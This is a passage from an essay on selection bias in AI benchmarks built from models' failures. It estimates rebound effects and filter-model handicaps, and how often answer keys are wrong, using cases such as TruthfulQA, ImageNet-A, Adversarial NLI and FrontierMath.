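The formula can also account for guessing. Suppose a model either knows the answer to a question or picks one of the options at random, and let *g* be the chance that a random pick is right. If the probability of knowing the answer follows a Beta distribution, the expected score on a new run after *k* failed filter attempts is *g* + (1−*g*) × *a*/(*a*+*b*+*k*). With four options and a flat distribution, this gives 50% after one attempt and 36% after five. The expected score never falls below 25%, however many attempts the makers add. A launch score of 0% on a four-option test was therefore almost certainly calculated from the same answers used for filtering.

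A real model that doesn't know the answer may pick the same wrong option every time instead of guessing afresh, so its score on a new run can be lower than 25%. In that case it is better to treat its choices as ordinary right and wrong answers and use the original formula with no correction for guessing.

### An equally able outside model

In practice, the second score on a chart usually belongs to a different model. Suppose this outside model has the same expected score on the pool as the filter model. On a fraction *c* of the questions, it also has the same *p*. On the rest, its *p* has nothing to do with the filter model's. If the shared questions are no easier or harder than the others, its expected score on the filtered set is

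*c* × *a*/(*a*+*b*+*k*) + (1−*c*) × *a*/(*a*+*b*).

The first part is the rebound on the shared questions. The second is the full pool score on the others, where the filter model's failures don't help predict the outside model's. With *c* = 0.6, a flat pool and one attempt, the outside model scores 0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 50%, or 40%. A chart would show a gain of 40 points between two equally able models. The filter model would gain 33 of these points if it were run again, and the other 7 come from weaknesses that the outside model doesn't share.

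More attempts reduce the filter model's rebound more than they reduce the outside model's score. With five attempts, the filter model's expected score on a new run falls from 33% to 14%, but the outside model's falls only from 40% to 29%. The outside model's score can't go below 20%, because the second part of the formula does not depend on *k*. The gap between the two models doubles from about 7 points to about 14. Makers who test one model many times keep fewer questions that it missed through bad luck, but they select more strictly for its particular weaknesses.

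In this simple picture, *c* is the correlation between the two models' values of *p* across the pool. Estimating it requires several attempts per question from both models, because luck in single answers makes the correlation look too low. The attempts should also cover the whole pool, because the filtered set leaves out most of the questions the filter model is good at. For real pairs of models, the questions will rarely divide so neatly into shared and unrelated ones. The one HMMT problem that GPT-5 never solved is a small example of an unshared weakness, because GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same developer, solved it at least once.

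OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduces FrontierScience, a set of expert-written science problems. OpenAI discarded some tasks that its internal models got right, and says it therefore expects the test to be somewhat biased against those models. GPT-5.2 still came first on the olympiad-style part, with 77% against 76% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If GPT-5.2 resembles the internal models, this one-point lead may understate the real difference. Calculating by how much would require the number of discarded tasks and the number of attempts at each.

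### Several filter models

When several models filter the questions, the rebound depends on how much their errors overlap. If all the models had the same *p* on every question, filtering with four models that each make one attempt would be the same as filtering with one model that makes four. If their errors were unrelated, only a model's own failure would affect its expected score, so each would score 33% on a flat pool when run again, as it would after filtering with a single attempt of its own.

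For an intermediate case, suppose all models share the same *p* on 60% of a flat pool and each has its own unrelated *p* on the other 40%.

| Filter | Share of pool kept | Filter model, new run | Equally able outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, four attempts | 20% | 17% | 30% |
| Four models, one attempt each | 14.5% | 20% | 22% |

Both filters use four answers per question, but the panel of four keeps the outside model's score much lower, and the filter models and the outside model score nearly the same. A question that is hard for only one model seldom survives, because the other three would also have to fail it. As a result, shared questions rise from 60% of the pool to 83% of the filtered set. The benefit depends on a varied panel, because four versions of the same model would behave more like a single model with four attempts.

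Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, went through a stricter filter of this kind. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how Apex's makers searched 2025 contests for problems that the best models were likely to fail. They then ran four models from different developers (Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5) four times each on every problem. The 12 problems that all four models failed every time became Apex. Another 48, which at least one model had failed at least once, became the Apex Shortlist. The makers also checked by hand that the problems were correct and unambiguous.

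If the pool had been flat, with 60% of it shared as before, an equally able outside model would be expected to score about 6% on Apex. The makers had already picked out difficult problems, so the true figure is probably lower. Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on Apex 2025* lists the scores of later models:

| Model | Score on Apex |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% |
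| Gemini 3 Pro | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |

Each problem is worth about 8 points, so the filter could account for most of the lowest score and part of the next, but not for 80%. Models also improved just as sharply on an unfiltered contest, the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model released before the 2025 contest scored just under 5% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 problems. Most of the steep rise on Apex was therefore real.

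The Shortlist's rule was loose, so the list may contain quite a few problems that the filter models nearly always solve. If each of the four models solves a problem 95% of the time, there is still a 56% chance that at least one of the 16 answers will be wrong.

### The same bias in ImageNet-v2

The best-measured case of this bias comes from image recognition, where the noisy answers came from people. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs with labels such as "throne" or "goldfish". In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNet-v2, to find out whether models would do as well on new photographs chosen the same way as ImageNet's. They gathered candidates from Flickr and showed each to about ten crowd workers. A photo's selection frequency was the share of workers who said it fitted its label. They then chose photos for each category so that the selection frequencies matched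 those of ImageNet. Models still scored an average of 11.7 percentage points lower on the new set.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to luck in the workers' votes. On average, Flickr candidates matched their labels less well than ImageNet photos, which had already been selected. A high score from ten workers was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr photo than for an ImageNet photo.

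Suppose someone wants to match fair coins to a pile of coins rigged to always land heads. They flip each fair coin ten times and keep those that land heads every time, which about one in a thousand will do. These coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, and only more flips can tell them apart. Ten more would expose nearly all the fair coins. Similarly, the logged failures used to filter a test can't show which questions the model always fails and which it failed by chance, so the model has to be run on them again.

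Engstrom and colleagues did the equivalent of those extra flips by showing every ImageNet-v2 photo, and a sample of the originals, to 40 new workers. In the first study, the new photos had seemed slightly better than the originals, with an average selection frequency of 73% against 71%. In the second, both figures rose, probably because the study screened its workers, but the new photos scored lower than the originals, at 80.7% against 85.2%.

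Matching the photos again with the new votes cut the drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still a noisy measure, so Engstrom and colleagues also estimated the remaining error in two ways. A general statistical correction reduced the drop to 4.6 points. Modeling the true selection frequencies as a mixture of Beta distributions reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. By the last estimate, noisy selection caused about 8 of the 11.7 points.

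They also reanalyzed the original votes to rule out differences between the two groups of workers. When they redid the matching with five votes per photo instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise was the cause. When they chose photos using five votes and checked them with the remaining votes, the first five overstated the selection frequency by 2 to 3 points.

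They illustrate the bias with a simplified version in which both collections follow Beta distributions. With *n* votes per photo, a share (*a*+*b*)/(*a*+*b*+*n*) of the new set behaves as if it came straight from the unselected Flickr pool. The same factor multiplies the pool score in the rebound formula, with attempts in place of votes. If *a* and *b* are both 2, the share is 29% with ten votes and 9% with forty.

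Before the correction, each point that models gained on ImageNet went with a gain of about 1.13 points on ImageNet-v2. After it, the gain was 1.01 points, with a margin of error of 0.09, so there was no longer good evidence that scores rose faster on the new set. The selection that made ImageNet-v2 scores too low relied on people's votes, not models' failures. Still, it shows that a careful team can select on a noisy measure, check that the averages match, and have an error much larger than the margins it reports.

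### The experts behind GPQA Diamond

The same thing can happen to the human score that people compare models with. GPQA has 448 four-option science questions written by specialists. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), other experts in the relevant fields scored 65% on it, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in hindsight. Skilled people from other fields scored 34% with more than half an hour per question and free web access. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong.

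Choosing questions that experts got right raises those experts' scores, just as choosing a model's failures lowers the model's score. By the same reasoning as before, the expected score on a new attempt after *k* correct answers in a row is (*a*+*k*)/(*a*+*b*+*k*). On a flat pool, if someone answered a set of questions correctly twice in a row, their expected score on a third attempt would be 75%, not 100%.

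The 81.2% that Stanford HAI gives for human experts on Diamond most likely comes from the validators whose answers decided which questions stayed. Since the score is below 100%, the makers must have kept some questions that a validator first got wrong, perhaps because the validator later accepted the official answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company recruited its own experts with PhDs to take the test. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, a reposted press report, gives their score as just under 70%, more than 11 points below the validators' score.

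Selection would produce a gap in this direction. New experts as able as the validators should score lower on Diamond than the validators did, but higher than the 65% that experts scored on the full set, and 70% falls in that range. But the gap could have other causes. Diamond's questions were also selected because most non-experts got them wrong, which may have made them harder for experts too. The two groups may have had different amounts of time or different incentives. *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (baoilleach, 2026) suggests that OpenAI's experts may also have answered questions outside their own subjects. If each of them had taken the whole test and got everything right in their own field, a total of 69.7% would mean that they scored about 55% in the other two fields. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

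The date at which AI seemed to overtake experts depends on which of the two baselines is used. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 78% in September 2024, and OpenAI announced it as the first model to surpass human experts on Diamond. That score is below the 81.2% baseline. In baoilleach's list of OpenAI models, which omits o3, the first to score above 81.2% is GPT-5, released in August 2025. The choice of baseline no longer matters for the newest models, because the leaders score about 95% in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). Vals AI has stopped running the test on new releases.

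## How to measure whether the filter models are marked down more than others

A calculated rebound depends on guesses about how much a model's answers vary and how many of its errors other models share. Anyone who can run the models on the published questions can measure both instead. Three comparisons each isolate a different part of a low launch score.

| Comparison | What to run | What the difference shows |
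|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | The filter model again, on the filtered set, with the same prompt and settings | Failures that happened by chance |
| Outside comparison | Outside models about as strong as the filter model, on the filtered set | Weaknesses peculiar to the filter model |
| Unfiltered comparison | All the models, on questions from the same source that no filter touched | How far the filter lowered each model's score |

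The last two work best together. Suppose the filter model scores 60% on the unfiltered questions and 20% on a new run of the filtered ones, while an outside model scores 60% and 35%. The filter model's score drops by 40 points and the outside model's by 25, so the filter model is marked down by an extra 15 points. Because this method compares drops rather than scores, the two models need not be exactly equal in strength.

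Small handicaps are hard to detect. If two models get different results on a share *d* of *n* questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is roughly √(*d*/*n*). With 500 questions and different results on 20% of them, the standard error is two points. The difference between two such gaps, one on 500 filtered questions and one on 500 unfiltered ones, has a standard error of nearly three points, so a handicap of less than about six points could easily be chance.

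### Retrained copies on AdversarialQA

A chatbot's answers vary, so a run can be repeated just by asking it the same questions again. A classifier like BERT gives the same answers every time, so the nearest equivalent is to train a new copy on the same data from a different random starting point.

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, did this for the test now called AdversarialQA. Paid writers wrote questions about a passage of text and kept trying until a model chose the wrong words as the answer. The three filter models, each used for a separate set of questions, were BiDAF (an older reading model) and the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. Each scored 0% on its own test questions, counting only answers that matched the key exactly. Ten copies of each model, retrained with different random seeds, averaged 11.6% for BiDAF, 18.9% for BERT and 16.1% for RoBERTa. A chart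 that started from these zeros would therefore show a gain of 12 to 19 points from a change of random seed.

There are three sets, so each filter model is also an outside model for the other two. The table gives exact-match scores for models trained only on SQuAD, an ordinary reading test, again averaged over ten copies.

| Model | SQuAD | Questions written against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
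|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 56.7% | 11.6% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| BERT | 74.8% | 46.4% | 24.4% | 17.3% |
| RoBERTa | 73.2% | 48.9% | 31.3% | 16.1% |

(BERT's 24.4% is higher than the 18.9% above, presumably because some training setting differed.)

Questions written against stronger models were harder for all the models, including BiDAF. But RoBERTa scored 6.9 points higher than BERT on the questions written against BERT and 1.2 points lower on those written against RoBERTa, so the two handicaps add up to about eight points. How to divide them depends on how the two models would compare on questions written against neither. RoBERTa led by 2.5 points on the BiDAF questions, and if that is the baseline, each model lost about four points by being the filter. The whole handicap is BERT's if the baseline is ordinary SQuAD questions, where BERT was already slightly ahead. The BiDAF questions are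 probably the better choice, since people wrote them in the same way, but the division can depend heavily on how "similar strength" is defined.

When Bartolo and colleagues trained the models on SQuAD and all three sets, BERT still beat RoBERTa on RoBERTa's questions (43.0% to 41.6%), and RoBERTa still beat BERT on BERT's (55.1% to 52.1%). Each type of model may therefore have weaknesses of its own that a new seed does not remove, though both gaps are small for a test of 1,000 questions.

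### Eighteen filter models and four tests

Phang and colleagues ran the main controlled experiment on this question. They used each of 18 language models in turn as the filter model, then scored all 18 on the examples that remained. The models ranged from very small ones to the largest versions of DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. They ran this on four tests that had not been filtered before: the inference tests MNLI and SNLI, and the multiple-choice common-sense tests Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

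The filter was AFLite, the method used to filter Winogrande. It removes questions whose answers simple classifiers can predict. Phang and colleagues changed it so that the classifiers learned only from training questions. They also removed every test question that passed the threshold in a round, instead of a limited number. For most filter models, the first round removed more than half of the test questions.

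The filter models were trained on only a small part of each test's training data, while the models scored on the filtered tests were separate copies trained on nearly all of it. A filter model's handicap in this experiment must therefore come from the base model that both copies share, not from running the same trained copy twice. The base model is the model as its developer released it, before any training on the test's subject. Phang and colleagues averaged their results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

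Stronger filter models generally produced tests that were harder for all models. On the full MNLI test, 16 of the 18 models scored between 81% and 91%. After filtering with the strongest model, a large DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, where chance is 33%. SNLI scores also fell to only slightly above chance. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed far above chance even with the strongest filters.

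The weakest models were an exception, doing slightly better on three of the four tests as the filter models got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models may rely on the same crude rules of thumb. A weak filter model would then keep questions on which those rules fail, which other weak models would also get wrong. A stronger filter model would answer those questions correctly, so the filter would remove them. If so, a handicap can extend to models that work like the filter model.

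The models' ranking changed with the filter. Strong filters greatly distorted it on MNLI and SNLI. On the two commonsense tests, stronger models still tended to rank higher, but their exact order varied with the filter.

Phang and colleagues give two possible readings of this. One is that filtered tests are unreliable for comparing models, since the winner depends partly on which model the makers used as the filter. The other is that strong filters leave mostly questions that no model can answer, so scores crowd together near chance and small differences decide the ranking. On MNLI and SNLI, the scores were between about 35% and 45%. Eighteen models spread evenly over ten points would be 0.6 points apart, while the standard error of a single score on 1,000 questions is about 1.5 points. Rankings would therefore be unstable even if the filter affected every model equally.

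Crowding probably explains much of the disorder on MNLI and SNLI, but it cannot explain why the filter models fell in rank. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank after filtering by its own base model. Nearly every model fell, usually by several places, and none rose. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. Random variation would mostly lower the rank of a model near the top, because it has little room to rise, but it should move models in the middle up about as often as down. Crowding alone also doesn't easily explain the inconsistent order on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most scores were well above chance.

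Nearly all 18 models in the experiment belong to BERT's broad family, and none is a large text-generating model like GPT-3. AFLite works from embeddings rather than a model's final answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a test built from a chatbot's logged failures. The filters also tended to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed, which could lower every model's score without making the test harder in any useful sense.

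### When a model scores below chance

Phang and colleagues also tested their models on two existing tests, Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA. For Adversarial NLI, they trained the models only on MNLI and SNLI. On round 1, which people wrote to fool BERT, about half the models scored at chance and the stronger ones scored well above it. On rounds 2 and 3, which were written to fool RoBERTa, most models scored at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-large scored markedly below chance.

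A score below chance is informative because ordinary difficulty can't produce it. A model does worse than guessing only if it systematically picks wrong answers, as it will on a test if somebody chose the questions because the model got them wrong. Common misconceptions can have the same effect without a filter, so it helps to check whether models of a different type also score below chance.

The original results for Adversarial NLI allow such a check. Nie and colleagues scored BERT and RoBERTa after training both on MNLI and SNLI alone:

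| | MNLI | Round 2, written against RoBERTa | Round 3, written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.7% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 90.8% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa scored four points higher than BERT on the ordinary test but three to seven points lower on the questions written to fool filter models that shared its base model. This copy of RoBERTa had less training data than the filter models, and the writers had never tested their questions on it. Its disadvantage came from the shared base model. Nie and colleagues similarly concluded from the filter models' own low scores that the writers had found weaknesses of the whole class of model rather than of one trained copy. BERT also scored a few points below chance, which suggests that it shared some of these weaknesses.

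A classifier's probabilities give more detail than its right and wrong answers. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) reports that the BERT model used as the filter for round 1 gave the correct label an average probability of 10% to 13% on that round, depending on the type of question, and roughly 25% to 34% on the two later rounds. Many of its round 1 failures were therefore confident mistakes rather than near misses, and a slightly different copy of the model might have repeated those mistakes.

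The results on AdversarialQA were similar but milder. Almost every model got more than 10% of the answers exactly right, scores fell as the filter model got stronger, and the filter models showed signs of an extra loss. Phang and colleagues are cautious about both tests, because only two of their 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-large, had served as filters. They advise test makers to score a wide range of models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the filter model's score.

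### TruthfulQA and the claim that larger models do worse

*TruthfulQA* makes the unfiltered comparison unusually easy because it includes both filtered and unfiltered questions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people answer wrongly because of a myth or misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They tried an initial set on the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly over several attempts. This left 437 filtered questions. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model.

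TruthfulQA reports each model's average truth score on all 817 questions and on the 380 unfiltered ones. A model's average on the 437 filtered questions is 817 times its overall score, minus 380 times its unfiltered score, all divided by 437.

| Model | Unfiltered questions | Filtered questions (calculated) | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, with the prompt used in the filter | 28.4% | 14.4% | 14.0 |
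| GPT-3 175B, no prompt | 31.5% | 24.0% | 7.5 |
| GPT-3 175B, prompt asking for careful answers | 59.5% | 57.8% | 1.7 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 25.8% | 21.7% | 4.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 28.7% | 23.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 29.8% | 28.9% | 0.9 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 37.5% | 39.6% | −2.1 |

The average drop across the 13 other models was about 2.5 points. The filter model's handicap was therefore about 11 or 12 points, well beyond the standard error of roughly three points on its own drop. Nearly all of that drop disappeared when the same GPT-3 model was told to research each answer and avoid common myths. The handicap depended on both the model and the prompt, so a repeat run with a different prompt will combine the rebound with the new prompt's effect.

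The best-known result from TruthfulQA is that the largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that larger models are better at imitating what people write, including their misconceptions. But they had filtered the questions against the largest GPT-3, so the filter could also explain the result. They acknowledge that the questions might exploit weaknesses of large models other than imitation.

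On all 817 questions, the scores of the four GPT-3 models fell with each increase in size, from 33.0% to 30.9%, 23.6% and 20.9%. On the unfiltered questions, they were 37.8%, 31.6%, 25.8% and 28.4%. On these, the largest model scored slightly higher than the second largest, so the filter can account for the largest model coming last on the full set. It can't account for the general decline, because scores also fell with size in GPT-Neo and GPT-J, a family of open models that Lin and colleagues did not use as filters. On the unfiltered questions, they went from 38.4% for the smallest model to 28.7% for the largest. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) also notes that the filter naturally lowers the score of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and that the pattern appears in other families.

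Lin and colleagues also changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, for example by replacing "broomsticks" with "mops" in a question about what they can be used for. Larger models did better on these, so the form of the questions was not the problem. Paraphrasing the original questions hardly changed the scores. They accept that these checks don't rule out a subtler weakness in how the models handle meaning. They wrote the unfiltered questions after seeing what fooled GPT-3, so those questions are not quite neutral and the true handicap may be larger than 12 points.

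Later models did not show this decline with size. *WebGPT* (2021) describes versions of GPT-3 that could search the web. All of them beat every plain GPT-3 model on TruthfulQA, and the larger ones did better. Lin and colleagues later added results in which large models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI also improved with size, though slowly, on a multiple-choice version of the test.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI trained further on people's ratings of its answers. Only a small part of its improvement over GPT-3 came from the filter. The gain was a couple of percentage points smaller on the questions that had not been filtered against GPT-3, but still significant. *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) tested a new way for GPT-2 and Meta's Llama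 2 models to choose between answers, and found that it generally helped slightly more on the filtered questions.

### ImageNet-A

The filter had a more visible effect on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photos that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected to fool image classifiers (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019). They downloaded photos for 200 ImageNet categories from websites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ten crops of each photo. They removed a photo if the networks classified any crop correctly, or if either network gave the right category a probability above 15%. The filter left 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photos. They then limited how often the same mistake could appear and picked clear photos by hand, which left 80 dragonfly photos.

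A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on the finished set. Guessing would score 0.5%, and ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on normal photos of the same categories. The rebound was small because requiring a model to fail on ten crops and give the correct class a low probability is much like requiring it to fail on several attempts.

The outside comparison shows little handicap at first. DenseNet-121, a network with a different design, also scored 2.2%. But some newer designs did much better:

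| Model | Score on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-50, with redesigned blocks | 14.6% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2% |

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted 204 models' scores on ImageNet-A against their scores on ordinary ImageNet photos of the same categories. The trend bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among stronger models each extra point on ImageNet went with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. On new photos that nobody had filtered against a model, such as those in ImageNet-v2, accuracy dropped less at first, but later models closed the gap slowly.

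A steep slope alone doesn't prove a handicap. The filter kept only 11% of the dragonfly photos. If a new model correctly classified an additional 1% of all the dragonfly photos, and all of those were in the filtered set, its score on that set would rise by about nine points. Any set made only of failures magnifies even real progress this way. The position of the bend is better evidence that the filter shaped the results. If the photos were hard for reasons unrelated to ResNet-50, there would be no particular reason for scores to start climbing just where models overtake it.

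### Outside models that are not really outside

The outside comparison can overstate or understate the handicap. It overstates it if the outside models are better at the task for some other reason. DeiT-small, for example, has about as many parameters as Res2Net-50 but scored 19.0% on ImageNet-A against 14.6%. Its developers had trained it with a technique that blends pairs of images, and this technique alone raised ResNet-50's score from 2.2% to 6.6%. The gap between DeiT-small and Res2Net-50 may therefore come as much from training as from design. The same problem arises when a newer chatbot reasons at length before answering and the filter model did not. Comparing the models on unfiltered questions helps, unless the new method is especially useful on the kind of question that survived the filter.

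The comparison understates the handicap if the outside models are related to the filter model. A copy of RoBERTa with different training data also had trouble with Adversarial NLI, and InstructGPT was built from GPT-3. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, two later GPT-3 models, did significantly better on TruthfulQA's unfiltered questions than on its filtered ones. OpenAI had withdrawn the original filter model, so the paper could not test it, and nobody can now do a repeat run on TruthfulQA.

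Models with different designs can fail on the same images because they learned from the same data. Most of the networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested had learned from the same 1,000 ImageNet categories. To see whether this explained the shared failures, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on photographs of scenes and then on ImageNet. It scored 1.6%, no better than without the scenes. Starting instead with a version of ImageNet about ten times larger raised the score to 11.4%, so more varied data did help the same design.

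It is best to separate outside models that share a base model, a developer or much of their training data with the filter model from those that don't. If the related models' scores drop more than those of unrelated models of similar strength, the handicap probably affects them too, and only the unrelated models' scores give a fair estimate of it. If both groups' scores drop by the same amount, the questions may be hard for all current models, or the unrelated models may have learned the same mistakes from text or images that every developer uses. Human scores can show that the questions are answerable, but not why models fail them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would get about 90% on ImageNet-A, which suggests that most of its photos are recognisable.

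## How to check whether the filter has collected wrong answer keys

The comparisons so far assume the answer key is right. The key is wrong more often in a filtered set than in an ordinary test, because the filter keeps questions the model was marked wrong on, including those where the mistake is in the key.

Suppose 20 questions in a pool of 1,000 have wrong keys, and the filter model answers 80% of the other 980 correctly. It fails 196 of those and appears to fail all 20 with wrong keys, so the filtered set has 216 questions, 9% of them with wrong keys. If the model instead answers 95% of the 980 correctly, it fails only 49 of them, but the set still includes all 20 questions with wrong keys, which now make up 29% of it.

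| Filter model's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of the set with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 20 | 4% |
| 80% | 196 | 20 | 9% |
| 95% | 49 | 20 | 29% |
| 99% | 10 | 20 | 67% |

In general, if *w* is the share of wrong keys in the pool and *q* is the filter model's accuracy on sound questions, the share of wrong keys after filtering is *w* / (*w* + (1−*w*)(1−*q*)). The formula assumes that the model never matches a wrong key, but occasionally it will, by guessing or by making the same mistake as the question's author. The filter then discards the question. If the model matched a tenth of the wrong keys, the 9% would fall to 8%.

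Giving the filter model more attempts shrinks the rebound but raises the share of wrong keys in the filtered set. A model that missed a sound question through bad luck will probably get it right on a later attempt, which removes the question, but a question with a wrong key stays in even if the model answers it correctly every time. For example, if the model's chance of answering each sound question correctly follows a Beta(1.4, 0.6) distribution, which averages 70%, and 2% of the pool has wrong keys, then wrong keys make up 6% of the filtered set after one attempt, 26% after five and 46% after ten. Using a panel of several filter models has a similar effect.

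The hand check in *MMGist* shows the same thing in real data. It found that 27.8% of the shared failures were defective, which is about 193 questions, or less than 1% of the 23,250 in the pool. The pool probably had other defects, on questions where at least one model happened to match the key.

### Questions on which people disagree

The 18-model filtering experiment by Phang and colleagues gives indirect evidence that stronger filter models collect more doubtful keys. Two of their tests, MNLI and SNLI, include the labels that five crowd workers separately gave each question. The key is the label that at least three of the five chose.

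The questions AFLite removed in its first round had high agreement, whichever model did the filtering. Among the questions left after filtering, agreement fell almost steadily as the filter models got stronger. Stronger filter models did not consistently leave fewer questions on these two tests, so smaller sets alone don't explain the trend.

But low agreement doesn't prove that a key is wrong. Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the surviving questions are mislabelled, ambiguous, or so hard that careful people get them wrong. A key can also be unreliable even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose 60% of all crowd workers would say that one sentence contradicts another, and the other 40% would say it doesn't. A panel of five, deciding by majority vote, would still pick the less popular answer 32% of the time, and the key would then count the more popular answer as wrong.

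For such questions, Phang and colleagues suggest scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human labels instead of a single majority label. They also considered filtering with a varied panel of models, which they think might reduce the handicap of any one filter model. But it wouldn't help with low agreement among human labelers, which they found with every filter model.

### How FrontierMath chose its problems

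FrontierMath, a test made by Epoch AI, consists of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, from undergraduate to research level, and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. When Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024, the best models solved about 2% of the problems. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence*, more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, and other experts reviewed each one for accuracy and difficulty. It is unclear whether Epoch AI also tried the Tier 1–3 problems on models before accepting them.

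Tier 4 certainly had a filter. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes a reward of $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. The mathematicians made slow progress, so Epoch AI brought 30 of them together in Berkeley for a weekend in May 2025. They worked in groups of six to devise problems that they could solve but the model could not. One of them, Ken Ono, gave o4-mini what he considered a good PhD-level question, and it produced the answer in about ten minutes. By the end of the weekend, the groups had ten problems that it could not solve.

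In this procedure, people edit problems until the model fails. Before the meeting, Epoch AI asked each participant to prepare a problem, and to work with colleagues at the meeting on versions "resistant to current AI problem-solving strategies". A panel of judges then assessed the problems in their own fields. To calculate the rebound, a reader would need to know how many drafts o4-mini solved and how many tries it had at each one.

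Tier 4 scores stayed low for some months. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record score of 13%, set by GPT-5 Pro. All the models together had solved nine of the 48 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

### The audit of 2026

The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists the first corrections in January 2026. One Tier 4 problem had a faulty grader. When Epoch AI regraded the old answers, it found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. A second problem had a mistake in its wording, so Epoch AI fixed it and ran it again on every model that had scored above 10%. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. Each problem was worth about two points, and GPT-5.2 Pro benefited from both corrections.

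Epoch AI also found a mistake in the wording of one of its public sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the problem as printed, but the key gave the answer to the problem the author had intended. An error in the wording, the official answer or the grading program has the same effect on a score, so all three can count as wrong keys here.

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. Human reviewers then went through them. On June 12, Epoch AI released a second version after finding what Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls "small but critical errors" in 42% of problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the counts:

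| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the first version | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% |
| Problems in the second version | 295 | 43 |

Scores rose for all models, and their ranking stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4.

Repairs on this scale could double a strong model's score with no gain in its ability. Suppose a model had solved 17 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in the old version, or 35%, and none of the 17 was faulty. Removing the seven bad problems would leave 41 private problems and raise its score to 41%. If the 12 corrected problems were all private and the model solved them all, it would have 29 right answers, or 71%.

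Later in the year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of 41 problems. This is good evidence that the corrected keys are right, because FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, and a model is very unlikely to guess 40 of them. OpenAI funded the test and had access to the solutions of 28 of the original 48 private problems. But Astra missed only one problem, so it must also have solved nearly all of those whose solutions OpenAI didn't have.

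### How much of this the filter can explain

Tier 4, where the filter is documented, had a slightly lower share of errors than Tiers 1–3, which is evidence against blaming the filter for the 42%. Tier 4 has only 50 problems, so the five-point difference has a standard error of about seven points, and the true error rate in Tier 4 could still be somewhat higher than in Tiers 1–3. But there is no sign that errors are concentrated in Tier 4 the way they are in the 95% row of the table above.

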